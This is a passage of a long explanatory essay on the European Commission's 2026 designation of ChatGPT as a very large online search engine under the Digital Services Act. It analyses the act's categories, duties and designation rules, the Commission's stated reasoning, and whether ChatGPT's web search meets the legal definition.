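# Why the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine and not as a platform under the Digital Services Act

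## What the Digital Services Act regulates

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's general law on online intermediaries, which are companies that carry, store or help people find information supplied by others. It sets out these companies' duties and the conditions under which they are not liable for what their users post. The EU signed the act on 19 October 2022, and EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's official legal database, lists it as in force under the name Regulation (EU) 2022/2065. OpenAI released ChatGPT about six weeks after the signing, so nobody drafted the act's categories with it in mind.

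On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (VLOSE). *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) described this as a first for an AI chatbot. On the same day the Commission designated Reddit, a discussion site, and Roblox, a gaming service, as very large online platforms (VLOPs). The two labels carry overlapping but different duties. The way the act sorts services explains why it is possible to dispute which label suits ChatGPT.

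### Information that other people supply

Article 2 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) limits the regulation to intermediary services. It does not cover services that customers merely reach through an intermediary, so it can apply to a website that lists holiday flats but not to the letting of the flats. The act applies to a provider based in any country if it offers an intermediary service to people in the EU and has a substantial connection to the Union, such as a large number of users there. A website's being accessible in the EU is not enough to establish that connection.

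The definitions depend on the term "recipient of the service", which means any person or company that uses an intermediary, whether to look for information or to make it accessible. People who post a video and people who watch it are both recipients. Broadly, a service is an intermediary because it handles information that its recipients provide. This includes readers' comments on a newspaper's website but not the newspaper's own articles. ChatGPT composes its answers itself, which is one reason it was unclear how the act applied to it.

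Article 3(g) limits intermediary services to three kinds. A "mere conduit" service transmits information from users over a communication network or provides access to one. Home broadband is a common example, and *Who does the DSA apply to?*, a guide from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, also lists direct messaging. A "caching" service also transmits information from users, but keeps an automatic, temporary copy solely to pass it on more efficiently to others who request it. For example, content delivery networks keep copies of a popular website on servers near its visitors so that pages load faster. A "hosting" service stores information that a user provides, at that user's request. Online photo folders and social networks are both hosting services.

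Under Recital 29 (recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law that help readers interpret its articles), the category of a service depends "solely on its technical functionalities". A company therefore cannot choose the category through its marketing. The functionalities may change over time, and authorities have to assess them case by case. One product may also combine several kinds of service, in which case Recital 15 applies each set of rules only to the services within its scope.

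### Platforms have a place among the three, search engines do not

An online platform is a hosting service that also disseminates the stored information to the public at the user's request. Recital 13 describes platforms as a subcategory of hosting services and gives social networks and online marketplaces as examples. Reddit is a platform because anyone can read the threads its users post, whereas a service that only stores a user's private photos is a hosting service but not a platform.

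Search engines are harder to classify. Article 3(j) defines an online search engine as "an intermediary service" through which users can query, in principle, all websites and receive results in any format. Under Article 3(g), an intermediary service has to be a mere conduit, a caching service or a hosting service, but the act never specifies which of these a search engine is. Recital 28 says that virtual private networks, domain name services, content delivery networks, cloud infrastructure, online search engines and a few other technical services can benefit from the liability exemptions if they qualify as one of the three kinds. Recital 29 then gives examples of each kind, listing virtual private networks under mere conduit, content delivery networks under caching and cloud computing under hosting. Search engines are the only service named in recital 28 that recital 29 leaves out. The closest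 example is "paid referencing services", which sell advertisers a place beside search results and which recital 29 lists under hosting.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), two researchers at The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, argue in *Between search and platform* that search engines are hosting services. Search engines store their users' queries to improve and personalise results and to target advertising. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that a user who types a query implicitly requests that storage, because a modern search engine cannot work as people expect without it. They add that the act repeatedly treats search engines together with platforms, which are hosts by definition. During drafting, the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, had wanted to list search engines as a separate category of intermediary service, with the liability limits that apply to caching.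 The final text did not include this category, and Lorente and Gardhouse infer that search engines must belong to one of the existing ones.

Search engines may well be hosting services, but some of the arguments for this are weaker than others. The storage argument fits poorly with the words "at the request of", because a person who searches for a train timetable wants the timetable, and Lorente and Gardhouse concede that users may not think of storage as their aim. The joint treatment of platforms and search engines is also weak evidence, since two services can share a duty without belonging to the same category. The drafting history does support the view that search engines are not a fourth kind of intermediary service, but it does not establish which of the three kinds they are. The conditional wording of recital 28 suggests that the legislators left that to authorities and courts. Scholars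 have not agreed either. Lorente and Gardhouse quote the legal scholar Botero Arcila, who wrote in 2023 that search engines "don't fit squarely in the definition of any of the intermediaries", although she too thought hosting the most likely category.

The dispute has practical weight because the act attaches duties to these categories.

### Four layers of duty

Chapter III of the act sets out duties in layers, from a short list for every intermediary to a long one for the largest services.

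| Layer | Examples of what the provider must do | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| All intermediary services | Name a contact point for authorities and another for users; explain in its terms how it restricts content; report yearly on content moderation | 11–15 |
| Hosting services | Give people a way to report illegal content; tell users why it removed their material; alert the authorities to suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | 16–18 |
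| Online platforms | Run a complaints system; avoid manipulative design; label advertisements; protect minors | 19–28 |
| Very large online platforms and search engines | Assess and reduce systemic risks; pay for a yearly independent audit; open data to regulators and approved researchers | 33–43 |

Platforms where consumers buy from traders have further duties, such as checking who the traders are. Small companies are exempt from most of the platform duties unless the Commission has designated their service as very large.

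Under recital 41, a provider whose service falls into several categories must comply with the duties of all of them, so a very large social network has every duty in the table. The act has no layer for ordinary search engines. Below the size threshold, a search engine has the general duties of an intermediary and must publish its user numbers. (If Lorente and Gardhouse are right, it has the hosting duties as well.) Once it is large enough, it takes on the duties of the top layer but not those of the platform layer, which accounts for much of the practical difference between being classed as a search engine and as a platform.

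The top layer deals with systemic risks, meaning risks to society, whereas most of the lower duties concern individual pieces of content, the people who posted them, or how the provider presents its service. Article 34 requires the provider to examine its own service for four kinds of systemic risk: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections or public security; and harm in areas such as public health, the protection of minors and people's physical and mental well-being. The examination covers the design of the service and its algorithms, as well as how people use it. Article 35 then requires the provider to take reasonable and proportionate measures against any risks it finds.

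Recital 41 describes all these duties as independent of liability. A separate chapter of the act sets out when an intermediary is not liable for its users' information. A company that fulfils every duty in the table can still lose a lawsuit over a particular item of content, and neglecting a duty does not necessarily make it liable for what its users wrote.

### How a service enters the top tier

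Designation is the Commission's decision to place a named service in the top layer. Under Article 33, it depends mostly on how many people use the service. At least every six months, providers of platforms and search engines must publish the service's average number of monthly active users in the EU over the previous six months. The act calls these users "active recipients" and defines them separately for platforms and for search engines. The threshold is 45 million, roughly a tenth of the EU's population, and the Commission has to adjust it if the population changes by 5% or more.

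Before designating a service, the Commission consults the member state where the provider is established, or takes account of what that state's regulator has reported. It may rely on the provider's published figures, on figures it has requested, or on any other information it has. If it goes beyond the published figures, it must give the provider ten working days to comment. The Commission can designate a service even if the provider has published no figures.

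Article 33 requires the Commission to designate a service that reaches the threshold, regardless of how harmful the service is or how its owner has behaved. Once a service has enough users, the only remaining question is whether it is a platform, a search engine or neither. *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that ChatGPT had exceeded the threshold for some time before the Commission acted, while people debated whether a generative AI assistant could count as a search engine.

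Designation depends on a service's size and is not a finding of wrongdoing. In its press release of 31 August 2026, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, the Commission relied on the companies' own figures: the three services "declared that they reach at least 45 million average monthly users". Size was also the test in the first round, on 25 April 2023, when the Commission designated 17 platforms, including Wikipedia alongside Facebook, TikTok and the Amazon Store (European Commission, 2023).

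That first round also included two search engines, Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, which were the only ones in the top tier until ChatGPT joined them. Both are search engines in the ordinary sense, so the Commission had never had to decide how far the definition extends. The label applies to each service separately rather than to the company, and in 2023 the Commission designated Google Maps, Google Play, Google Shopping and YouTube as platforms. After the decisions of August 2026, the tier contained 28 services, according to *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons. A company that disagrees with its designation can go to the EU courts, as Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando have done.

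The duties of the top layer start to apply four months after the Commission notifies the company of the designation, which means January 2027 for ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox. The first risk assessment is due by the date the duties begin, and the first content moderation report is due within two months after that date. The Commission must end a designation if the service's user numbers stay below the threshold for an uninterrupted year.

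### Who supervises, and what a breach can cost

The member state where a provider has its main establishment ordinarily supervises it, through a national authority called the Digital Services Coordinator. If the provider has no establishment in the EU, the state where its legal representative is based supervises it. Once a service is designated, the Commission alone enforces the top layer of duties and may also enforce the lower layers. The national authority can still enforce the lower layers as long as the Commission has not opened proceedings on the same infringement. For ChatGPT, Pinsent Masons name the Commission and Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán as the regulators that can demand data. Designated companies also pay the Commission a yearly fee towards the cost of supervising them.

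Before the Commission can penalise a company for breaking the act, it must send the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to reply. The Commission can accept binding commitments from the company, close the case, or decide that the company has broken the act. If the company did so intentionally or negligently, the Commission may fine it up to 6% of its total worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year. It can also fine a company up to 1% of annual turnover for giving it misleading information, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover or income to force a company to comply.

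The act also caps fines under national law at 6%, so the maximum fine stays the same when a service enters the top tier. But the service then has more duties that it might breach, and a second regulator can fine it.

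## What the Commission decided and the reasons it has published

The Commission announced the designation of ChatGPT in press release IP/26/1772 and explained in two sentences why ChatGPT counts as a search engine. It described ChatGPT as an AI system that can respond to users' prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concluded that ChatGPT is therefore "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine under the DSA".

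The word "including" allows for the many prompts that ChatGPT answers without searching the web. But the Commission did not explain how much searching a service must do to count as a search engine. It also did not address whether ChatGPT is an intermediary service, although Article 3(j) requires every search engine to be one.

The Commission's reasoning on Reddit and Roblox follows the act more closely. It said that Reddit's users share and discuss content in communities devoted to a topic, and that Roblox's users publish games for others to play. It concluded that both are online platforms because they "enable users to disseminate third-party content to the public", which is close to the act's definition of a platform. The Commission wrote nothing about whether ChatGPT's users can do the same. This suggests that it did not see public dissemination as ChatGPT's purpose, but the press release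 contains no finding that ChatGPT falls outside the platform definition.

The act has no category called "hybrid service". The Commission had used the phrase seven months earlier, in *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026), and there it named both parts of the hybrid. It classed Channels, a feature for broadcasting updates to a wide audience, as an online platform, and said that private messaging remained outside that definition. For ChatGPT it named only the search part, without saying what the other part is or how the act treats it.

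The Commission also wrote in the press release that ChatGPT was "already subject to" the general obligations for search engines. In its view, then, ChatGPT was a search engine before 31 August, and the decision only moved it into the top tier. According to Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT's DSA designation means for OpenAI and the EU*, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT as subject to those general obligations in its transparency reports since 2024.

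### From the user figures to the decision

Officials had publicly left the question open for most of the previous year. On 22 October 2025 OpenAI reported an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function, far above the threshold for designation. The Commission responded that it was "assessing" the information, according to Stieffatre's article *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* for the Brussels news agency Agence Europe. It added that large AI models could fall under the act if they were integrated into a service it had already designated. The Commission may have meant this as one of several routes into the act. If it were the only one, ChatGPT would have been excluded, because OpenAI offers it as a standalone service.

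Two weeks later Politico reported that the Commission was undecided. PYMNTS drew on that report in *EU Wrestles With How To Apply the Digital Services Act to ChatGPT* (2025) and expected no decision before mid-2026. Joris van Hoboken, a law professor in Brussels, set out two options for Politico, each pairing a scope with a label. The Commission could confine the designation to the search function and call it a search engine, or cover everything the language model does and call it a platform or some other service.

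The clearest explanation by an official came in February 2026, when an unnamed source at the Commission told Agence Europe that ChatGPT is "like a search engine, it can redirect you to a website". The source said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as the chatbot Grok is. *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'* (Stieffatre, 2026) also quoted a written answer to members of the European Parliament, dated 2 February, in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission aimed to finish in the first quarter of the year, "without prejudging the outcome".

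The source's reason was that ChatGPT redirects people to websites, whereas the reason the Commission later published was that it searches the web. A chatbot could search the web to prepare an answer without giving users any links to follow. The source's reason fits the traditional idea of a search engine better, but the published one covers more of what ChatGPT does. An anonymous remark made six months before the decision is weak evidence of the Commission's final grounds. It does show that at least one person inside the institution was already comparing ChatGPT with a search engine and treating integration into a social network as a reason for a different result.

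The Commission made no decision in the first quarter. On 10 April the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that ChatGPT would probably come under the act's stricter rules, and the Commission confirmed the same day that it was still reviewing the matter. PYMNTS's *European Commission Reviews Whether ChatGPT Falls Under EU Digital Services Act Rules* (2026), summarising a Reuters report, said the review concerned whether ChatGPT was a large search engine. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that the user numbers exceeded the threshold and that officials were assessing them. He called for a "case-by-case" approach to large language models, but his quoted remarks did not name a category.

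By late July, Bloomberg had reported, citing a person familiar with the plan, that the Commission would designate ChatGPT's search function a very large online search engine, possibly in August. The next day, Regnier told Reuters that a designation was "definitely possible" and could "come sooner or later" (Stan, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox set for the EU's strictest platform rules*). Bloomberg's source was right about the category and the month, but the Commission named ChatGPT without limiting the designation to its search function.

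The Commission has not explained why it needed ten months. In November, PYMNTS noted that the act's definitions do not clearly cover language models and that the United States strongly opposed applying the act to American companies. Either could have slowed the decision, but no official has publicly said that either did.

### When the new duties begin

News reports gave conflicting deadlines for OpenAI to comply. Three gave the end of November: MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026), a summary published on 31 August; Hajdari's report for Euronews; and The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. Two gave the end of December: PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) and The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, which came from the Financial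 Times.

The additional duties apply to ChatGPT from January 2027, according to the European Commission's website, so they did not yet apply in early December 2026. The end of November would be too early, because it is only three months after the announcement and the required period is four. Four months counted from 31 August end on 31 December, which is close to the Commission's date. The exact day depends on when the Commission notified OpenAI, which it has not made public.

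The November date probably came from the Commission's first version of the press release. MLex attached the release to its summary, and several outlets are unlikely to have made the same arithmetic mistake independently. PPC Land noticed the day the release came out that it named the Irish regulator as Reddit's national supervisor, while the Commission's website named the Dutch one. A later copy gives the Dutch regulator and January 2027, which also suggests a correction. The reasoning on ChatGPT does not seem to have changed. Hajdari and PPC Land both reported it on the first day in terms that match the later copy, and Pinsent Masons quoted the same two sentences in full.

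### The full decision and OpenAI's response

A press release only summarises a designation. A fuller account of the Commission's reasoning would be in the decision, a separate legal document addressed to the company. On 4 September, The Next Web reported in *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* that the Commission had not published the decision, and called the extent of OpenAI's duties "guesswork" until it did. The Commission still marked the decision "not yet available" when it updated its register of designated services on 6 November 2026.

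The Commission may take a long time to publish its ChatGPT decision. The register links to the decisions of April 2023, which covered the first 19 services. The Commission has since designated ten more services but published only one of those decisions, on the clothing retailer Shein. It designated the online marketplace Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026, yet the register still has no public version of Temu's designation. The missing text therefore does not suggest any particular trouble over ChatGPT. It matters more for ChatGPT than for Temu, however, because there was real doubt about how to classify a chatbot, while a marketplace is clearly a platform.

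The Commission could also show how it interprets the designation in its first formal request for information, which asks a company to explain how it complies. The register of 6 November listed no such request to OpenAI about ChatGPT, and no proceedings. The timing has varied for other services. Temu received a request four weeks after its designation, while WhatsApp had none on the register more than nine months after its own.

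OpenAI has not publicly disputed the search engine label. In April it said only that it had published its search user numbers as the rules required, and in July it said that it continued to engage positively with the Commission. After the designation, a spokesperson said that the company was preparing to meet the additional requirements, according to The Irish Times. This does not rule out a legal challenge, because a company can comply with a decision while asking a court to annul it.

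OpenAI's time to challenge the designation in court has probably run out. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a company has two months from notification to challenge a decision addressed to it, and the procedural rules of the EU's General Court add ten days. If the Commission notified OpenAI on 31 August, the deadline was 10 November 2026. A later notification would move the deadline by the same number of days. No report of a challenge had appeared by early December, but the EU courts usually publish notice of a new case some weeks after receiving it, so a last-minute filing could still emerge. If OpenAI missed the deadline, it will generally be unable to contest the designation later, for example when appealing against a fine.

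ChatGPT's user numbers explain why it is "very large" but do not make it a search engine, so OpenAI could have accepted the first point and contested the second. The Next Web was therefore only partly right when it suggested, on the day of the designation, that a challenge would be awkward because the companies would be disputing a classification based largely on their own user numbers. OpenAI's transparency reports would have been the greater obstacle, because in them it had already accepted the general duties of a search engine.

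### Reasons that commentators have supplied

The Commission has published little of its reasoning, and some commentators have added reasoning that readers could mistake for the Commission's own. Slaughter and May wrote that the Commission had described ChatGPT as engaging with prompts by "retrieving, synthesising and presenting information", but the press release mentions only responding and searching. The word "synthesising" would suggest that the Commission had considered that ChatGPT composes its own answers and had decided that this did not matter. It may have done so in the full decision, but the published text does not show it. Hajdari similarly reported that the Commission had concluded that ChatGPT functions as a search engine and "not merely a platform", although the Commission made no such comparison in its announcement.

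Commentators also differ over what makes ChatGPT a hybrid. Tech Policy Press explained that its chat interface does not necessarily search the web, which would make it part search engine and part chatbot. João Pedro Quintais, a University of Amsterdam law professor cited by The Next Web, sees it as a mixture of search engine, online platform and something closer to a publisher of its own content. Tech Policy Press's explanation is closer to the Commission's wording. Quintais may describe the product more accurately, but nothing in the press release indicates that the Commission considers ChatGPT partly a platform or a publisher.

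The Next Web inferred a reason concerning liability that the Commission has not given. In an article of 4 September, it argued that the platform label would have given OpenAI a liability shield, by implying that the chatbot's output is other people's material which OpenAI merely hosts. The article called the search engine label "the safer choice" and wrote of the cost of "avoiding that concession", which gives the impression that the Commission chose the label for this reason. It cited no official or document to that effect, and liability does not come up in the press release's reasoning or in any of the officials' remarks reported between October 2025 and July 2026.

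## Does ChatGPT meet the definition of a search engine?

The Commission's published reason depends only on ChatGPT's ability to search the web. Article 3(j) also sets conditions on the queries, the range of websites and the results. It requires the service to be an intermediary service too, and whether ChatGPT is one is a separate and harder question. ChatGPT meets the rest of the definition when it searches the web, but probably not when it answers from its training alone.

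### How ChatGPT search works

OpenAI offers web search to all ChatGPT users, including free users and people who have not signed in. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. Users can also select Search from a menu or have ChatGPT redo an existing answer with web results.

The help page gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein on the surface of some immune cells. ChatGPT typically rewrites such a question before sending it to an outside search provider. It might send "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", review the results, and then send other providers a narrower query, such as "CHS-114 conference 2025". CHS-114 is an experimental drug that the researcher never mentioned. ChatGPT can also draw on the user's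 approximate location and, if the memory feature is on, on earlier conversations. A request for nearby restaurants from a vegan in San Francisco may become "good vegan restaurants San Francisco".

ChatGPT can run many searches for one answer. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, found that GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, could run from five to more than ten rounds of searches, while GPT-5.3 Instant usually ran two or three. Between searches, the model can open a page, click on links and look for particular text.

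Some of the results come from companies that run their own search engines. OpenAI states in its guidance for business and university customers that it sends queries to Microsoft's Bing without account details or IP addresses. Search Engine Land found Google's tracking markers in product links and concluded that Google's results reach ChatGPT through outside providers.

OpenAI also collects web pages itself. In its documentation for website owners, it describes two crawlers, OAI-SearchBot, which gathers pages for ChatGPT's search results, and GPTBot, which gathers pages that may be used to train its models. Website owners can allow one and block the other in robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may read. A third program, ChatGPT-User, visits pages in response to users' questions. OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to these visits because users initiate them.

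Some organisations with strict data rules use a version of ChatGPT search that does not consult the live web. As OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* explains, ChatGPT then searches only pages that OpenAI has already indexed and cached. OpenAI does not promise that this collection is complete or up to date.

After retrieving the pages, ChatGPT uses their text and the user's prompt to write an answer. The underlying model does not change. The answer may include citations that link to the sources, and a Sources button may list the cited pages and other relevant links. OpenAI advises users to open and check the sources because results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

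### Queries on any subject

The condition on queries is broad. In the text of the act on the Council of the European Union's website, a query can be on "any subject" and take the form of "a keyword, voice request, phrase or other input". The question about CCR8 qualifies because it is a phrase on a subject the researcher chose. It would also qualify if spoken aloud, since ChatGPT can search during voice conversations. The words "any subject" exclude specialised services, such as a site that searches only for flights. ChatGPT's restaurant reservation feature would not meet the condition if OpenAI offered it alone.

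Article 3(j) only requires the search to take place "on the basis of" the user's query, which leaves room for ChatGPT to rewrite the query before sending it to the search provider. One could object that the researcher never entered the rewritten query and may not have known that a search was under way. However, conventional search engines also change queries by correcting spelling and adding synonyms. ChatGPT goes further when it picks up the name of a drug from one search and uses it in the next, but it is still searching to help answer the researcher's question.

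ChatGPT can meet the definition in Article 3(j) even though many prompts, such as a request for a birthday poem, have nothing to do with search. The article covers a service that "allows" users to enter queries "in order to perform searches", and it sets no minimum share of searches. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT used search for 46% of queries, and a much lower share would still satisfy the wording.

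The act's definition of an online platform has an exception for minor, ancillary features, but its definition of a search engine has none, so even a word processor with a small web search box might meet it. ChatGPT is a clearer case, because people use its search function heavily and OpenAI provides an extension that makes ChatGPT the default search engine in Google's Chrome browser.

### "In principle, all websites"

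A search for new CCR8 drugs in ChatGPT could lead to a company's press release, a journal abstract, a conference programme or a patient's blog. ChatGPT is not limited to a list of sites chosen in advance, unlike the search box on a newspaper's website or a legal chatbot that consults a single database of judgments. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers*, a page of answers for website owners, uses almost the same terms as the act: "Any public website can appear in ChatGPT search."

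Website owners can opt out, however. If the journal that published the most important CCR8 trial blocks OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI's search crawler, ChatGPT will not show the journal's pages in its search answers, although a link may still appear. In Atlas, OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT may show a blocked page's link and title if another search provider supplied the address. To prevent this, the owner has to add a "noindex" tag to the page and let OpenAI's crawler read it.

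Lorente and Gardhouse reply that the words "in principle" allow for such gaps. Google, which is plainly a search engine, indexes about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages, and it lets publishers opt out by the same methods. Their reply is convincing, because if opt-outs disqualified a service, no lawful search engine could meet the definition. The result would be different if OpenAI had limited ChatGPT to a fixed set of approved publishers. When OpenAI launched the search function in 2024, it announced that partners such as Reuters and Le Monde had worked with it, and that partners would provide some content directly. But the function also drew on outside search providers, and any website could choose to appear.

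Article 3(j) does not require a provider to own the index it searches, so ChatGPT can qualify even though it often uses someone else's. The article covers a service that lets its users search, and the researcher in the example uses ChatGPT, even if Bing finds the pages and OpenAI is Bing's customer. DuckDuckGo and Ecosia have long relied largely on Bing's results, and people regard both as search engines. ChatGPT also no longer depends entirely on other companies' indexes, since the offline version of search runs on OpenAI's own.

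### "Results in any format"

ChatGPT gives the researcher a few paragraphs with citations instead of a ranked list of links. On a traditional view, a search engine finds documents for the user to read, whereas ChatGPT does much of the reading itself. Jacob Schaal, Maximilian Lenner and Tunmise Akinyemi, who argued for the designation in *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), respond that Article 3(j) does not require links. The definition covers results in any format that contains information related to the user's request, including a paragraph about CCR8 drugs.

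The EU's 2016 directive on network security defined a search engine as a service that returns "links". A 2019 regulation on how online platforms treat their business users replaced "links" with "results in any format", and the DSA adopted the newer wording. Legislators had therefore already dropped the requirement to return links, on which the objection depends.

They also came close to describing ChatGPT in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Recital 119, which Lorente and Gardhouse quote, says the DSA should be read in a "technology-neutral" way and gives the example of a chatbot that provides an online search engine. The chatbot "performs searches of, in principle, all websites", incorporates the results into its existing knowledge, and generates "a single output that combines different sources of information". Apart from the imprecise phrase about existing knowledge,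 this is what ChatGPT does with the question about CCR8.

Recital 119 of the AI Act is strong evidence of what the legislators thought the DSA's definition could cover, because the Parliament and the Council adopted both laws and took the recital's phrase "in principle, all websites" from that definition. But recitals are not binding, and a recital in one law cannot amend an article in another. Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo, in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), write that the AI Act does little to clarify its relationship with the DSA, and that recitals 118 and 119 only coordinate the two laws' rules on managing risk. They are right that the recitals leave open how the DSA's content moderation rules would apply to a chatbot, but recital 119 is clear that a chatbot that searches the web can be a search engine.

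### Generative answers in Google Search and Bing

Google and Bing, the two search engines that the Commission designated in 2023, now also show AI-written summaries with their results, and nobody argues that Google stops being a search engine when it shows one. A person who types the CCR8 question into Google may see a paragraph with source links that looks much like ChatGPT's answer. Lorente and Gardhouse cite research in which Google users who saw such a summary were about half as likely to click through to another website.

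The Commission has treated these features as part of the services it designated. In March 2024 it asked Google Search, Bing and six other designated services how they were managing the risks of generative AI. Two months later it ordered Microsoft to hand over internal documents about the generative features in Bing, including its chatbot, Copilot.

Article 3(j) does not require users to leave the search engine's own page, so the amount of traffic ChatGPT sends to other websites does not affect its classification. ChatGPT may send far fewer people to other websites than a conventional search engine does. Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi cite research by TollBit, a company that tracks AI traffic to publishers, which found that click-through rates from chatbots were 95.7% lower than from traditional search. ChatGPT's referrals have still grown fast. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it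 sent users to news websites 25 million times between January and May 2025, compared with 1 million the year before.

ChatGPT has to meet the definition through its own search function. Google and Bing show that a search engine can answer in prose, but answering in prose does not make a service a search engine. Google was a search engine before it added summaries and would remain one if it removed them, whereas ChatGPT began as a chatbot that could not search and now searches when a question requires it. *Governing AI Search*, a report by AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, accordingly treats Copilot inside Bing, Gemini within Google's services and ChatGPT as a standalone application in separate case studies.

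### The same definition in the Digital Markets Act

About six weeks before it designated ChatGPT, the Commission had to consider AI chatbots under a nearly identical definition of a search engine. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law meant to stop the largest digital companies from shutting out competitors. Its Article 6(11) requires Google to share anonymised search data, such as what people search for and which results they click, with other search engines on fair terms. Google's first offer excluded chatbots with search functions from receiving the data, according to PPC Land. It also removed 90% to 100% of unique queries.

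The Commission opened proceedings on 27 January 2026 to specify what Google had to do, and adopted a binding decision on 16 July. The Commission's page on the case, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, lists "AI chatbots offering search functionalities" among the eligible recipients of Google's data. Search Engine Journal explains that such a chatbot qualifies only if it also meets the DMA's definition of an online search engine. Google must start sharing the data in January 2027, the month ChatGPT's new duties under the DSA begin.

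The DMA takes its definition of a search engine from the 2019 regulation that replaced "links" with "results in any format". Its wording matches Article 3(j) of the DSA, except that it covers a "digital service" rather than "an intermediary service". The July decision is therefore good evidence that the Commission thinks a chatbot can satisfy the conditions on queries, websites and results, but it is no evidence that a chatbot is an intermediary.

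It would have been awkward for the Commission to treat chatbots as search engines when their providers wanted Google's data and then to deny, in August, that the best-known one was a search engine. But the two sentences it published about ChatGPT do not mention the DMA, so any influence is a guess. The common wording could also expose OpenAI to more regulation. Mathias Vermeulen and Laureline Lemoine, writing for Tech Policy Press, think the Commission might one day designate OpenAI a "gatekeeper", the DMA's term for the companies it regulates, if ChatGPT meets that law's thresholds.

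### Answers drawn only from training

Suppose the researcher simply asks what CCR8 is. ChatGPT can again answer with a paragraph about CCR8, but this time from its training, without sending a query to a search provider or consulting an index.

Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT also works like a search engine when it answers from its trained model alone. OpenAI trained its models on text from much of the internet, which compressed patterns in that text into the models' parameters, the numbers that determine their output. Lorente and Gardhouse compare the parameters to an index, because both allow a system to answer open-ended questions with information from across the web. They cite Hernandez and colleagues (2024), who found that language models sometimes recall facts through a simple mathematical operation. This operation resembles a lookup because it leads from the model's internal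 representation of a subject, such as a musician, to a related fact, such as the instrument the musician plays. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that it would be "overly formalist" to exclude ChatGPT because it does not search websites in the conventional way.

Lorente and Gardhouse's argument is partly persuasive from the user's point of view. A person who wants to know what CCR8 is has the same need whether or not ChatGPT searches for the answer, and may not notice the difference. The Commission has also interpreted the act by function before. Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi point to its December 2025 decision to fine the social network X €120 million, in which it took a "functional approach" to the word "provider". But that decision concerned which company was responsible for a service, whereas Lorente and Gardhouse's argument would stretch the description of what a service does.

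The main difficulty is the phrase "searches of, in principle, all websites". When ChatGPT explains CCR8 from its training, it does not search any websites. Google also searches a stored index rather than the live web, so the lack of a live connection is not the problem. OpenAI's offline search does not use the live web either, but it looks through stored copies of particular pages and can miss a page that is not in the collection. A model's parameters do not contain such a set of pages. Lorente and Gardhouse themselves accept that, after training, knowledge "can no longer be attributed to specific sources".

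Hernandez and colleagues found the simple, lookup-like pattern of recall for some kinds of fact but not for others, even when the model answered correctly. A perfect lookup of facts inside a model would still not be a search of websites. OpenAI also separates training from search, so a website can let GPTBot collect its text for training while refusing to appear in search, or the reverse.

Article 3(q), which defines the "active recipients" who count towards the threshold for designation, supports the same conclusion. For a search engine, these are users who have submitted a query and "been exposed to information indexed and presented on its online interface". Lorente and Gardhouse admit that the word "indexed" could be a problem for answers without web access, and they rely on the analogy between parameters and an index to overcome it. At one point they also misquote the phrase as "indexed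 or presented", which would be much easier to satisfy than the act's "indexed and presented".

They are right that Article 3(q) only identifies users and does not add a condition to Article 3(j). But unless the analogy holds, their reading would oddly make a chatbot that never searched the web a search engine with no active recipients. The Commission could then never designate it, however many people used it. It is more natural to conclude that the legislators did not have such a chatbot in mind.

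Recital 119 of the AI Act also favours the narrower reading. It describes AI systems as providing search engines "to the extent that" they search websites, which suggests that a chatbot meets the definition because of its searches. Vermeulen and Lemoine also relied on search in 2023, when they were among the first to argue for designating ChatGPT. They argued, among other things, that OpenAI was about to give ChatGPT web access, which would let it search "in principle, all websites".

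The broader reading would also cover too much. People can run a downloaded language model on a laptop with no internet connection. If answering from training counted as searching all websites, that model would be a search engine, and the words "searches" and "websites" would no longer limit the definition. A version of ChatGPT without web access would therefore probably fall outside Article 3(j), even if many people used it in place of Google.

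OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its reporting. Its page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, where it publishes its user numbers, covers only "ChatGPT search (i.e. our online search features)". But the definition applies to services rather than to individual answers, and ChatGPT as OpenAI offers it does search the web. ChatGPT can answer the question about CCR8 from training alone and still be a search engine, just as Google is still one with a calculator built into its results page. Whether the duties of a search engine extend to that answer depends on how much of ChatGPT the Commission designated.

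## Is a service that writes its own answers an intermediary?

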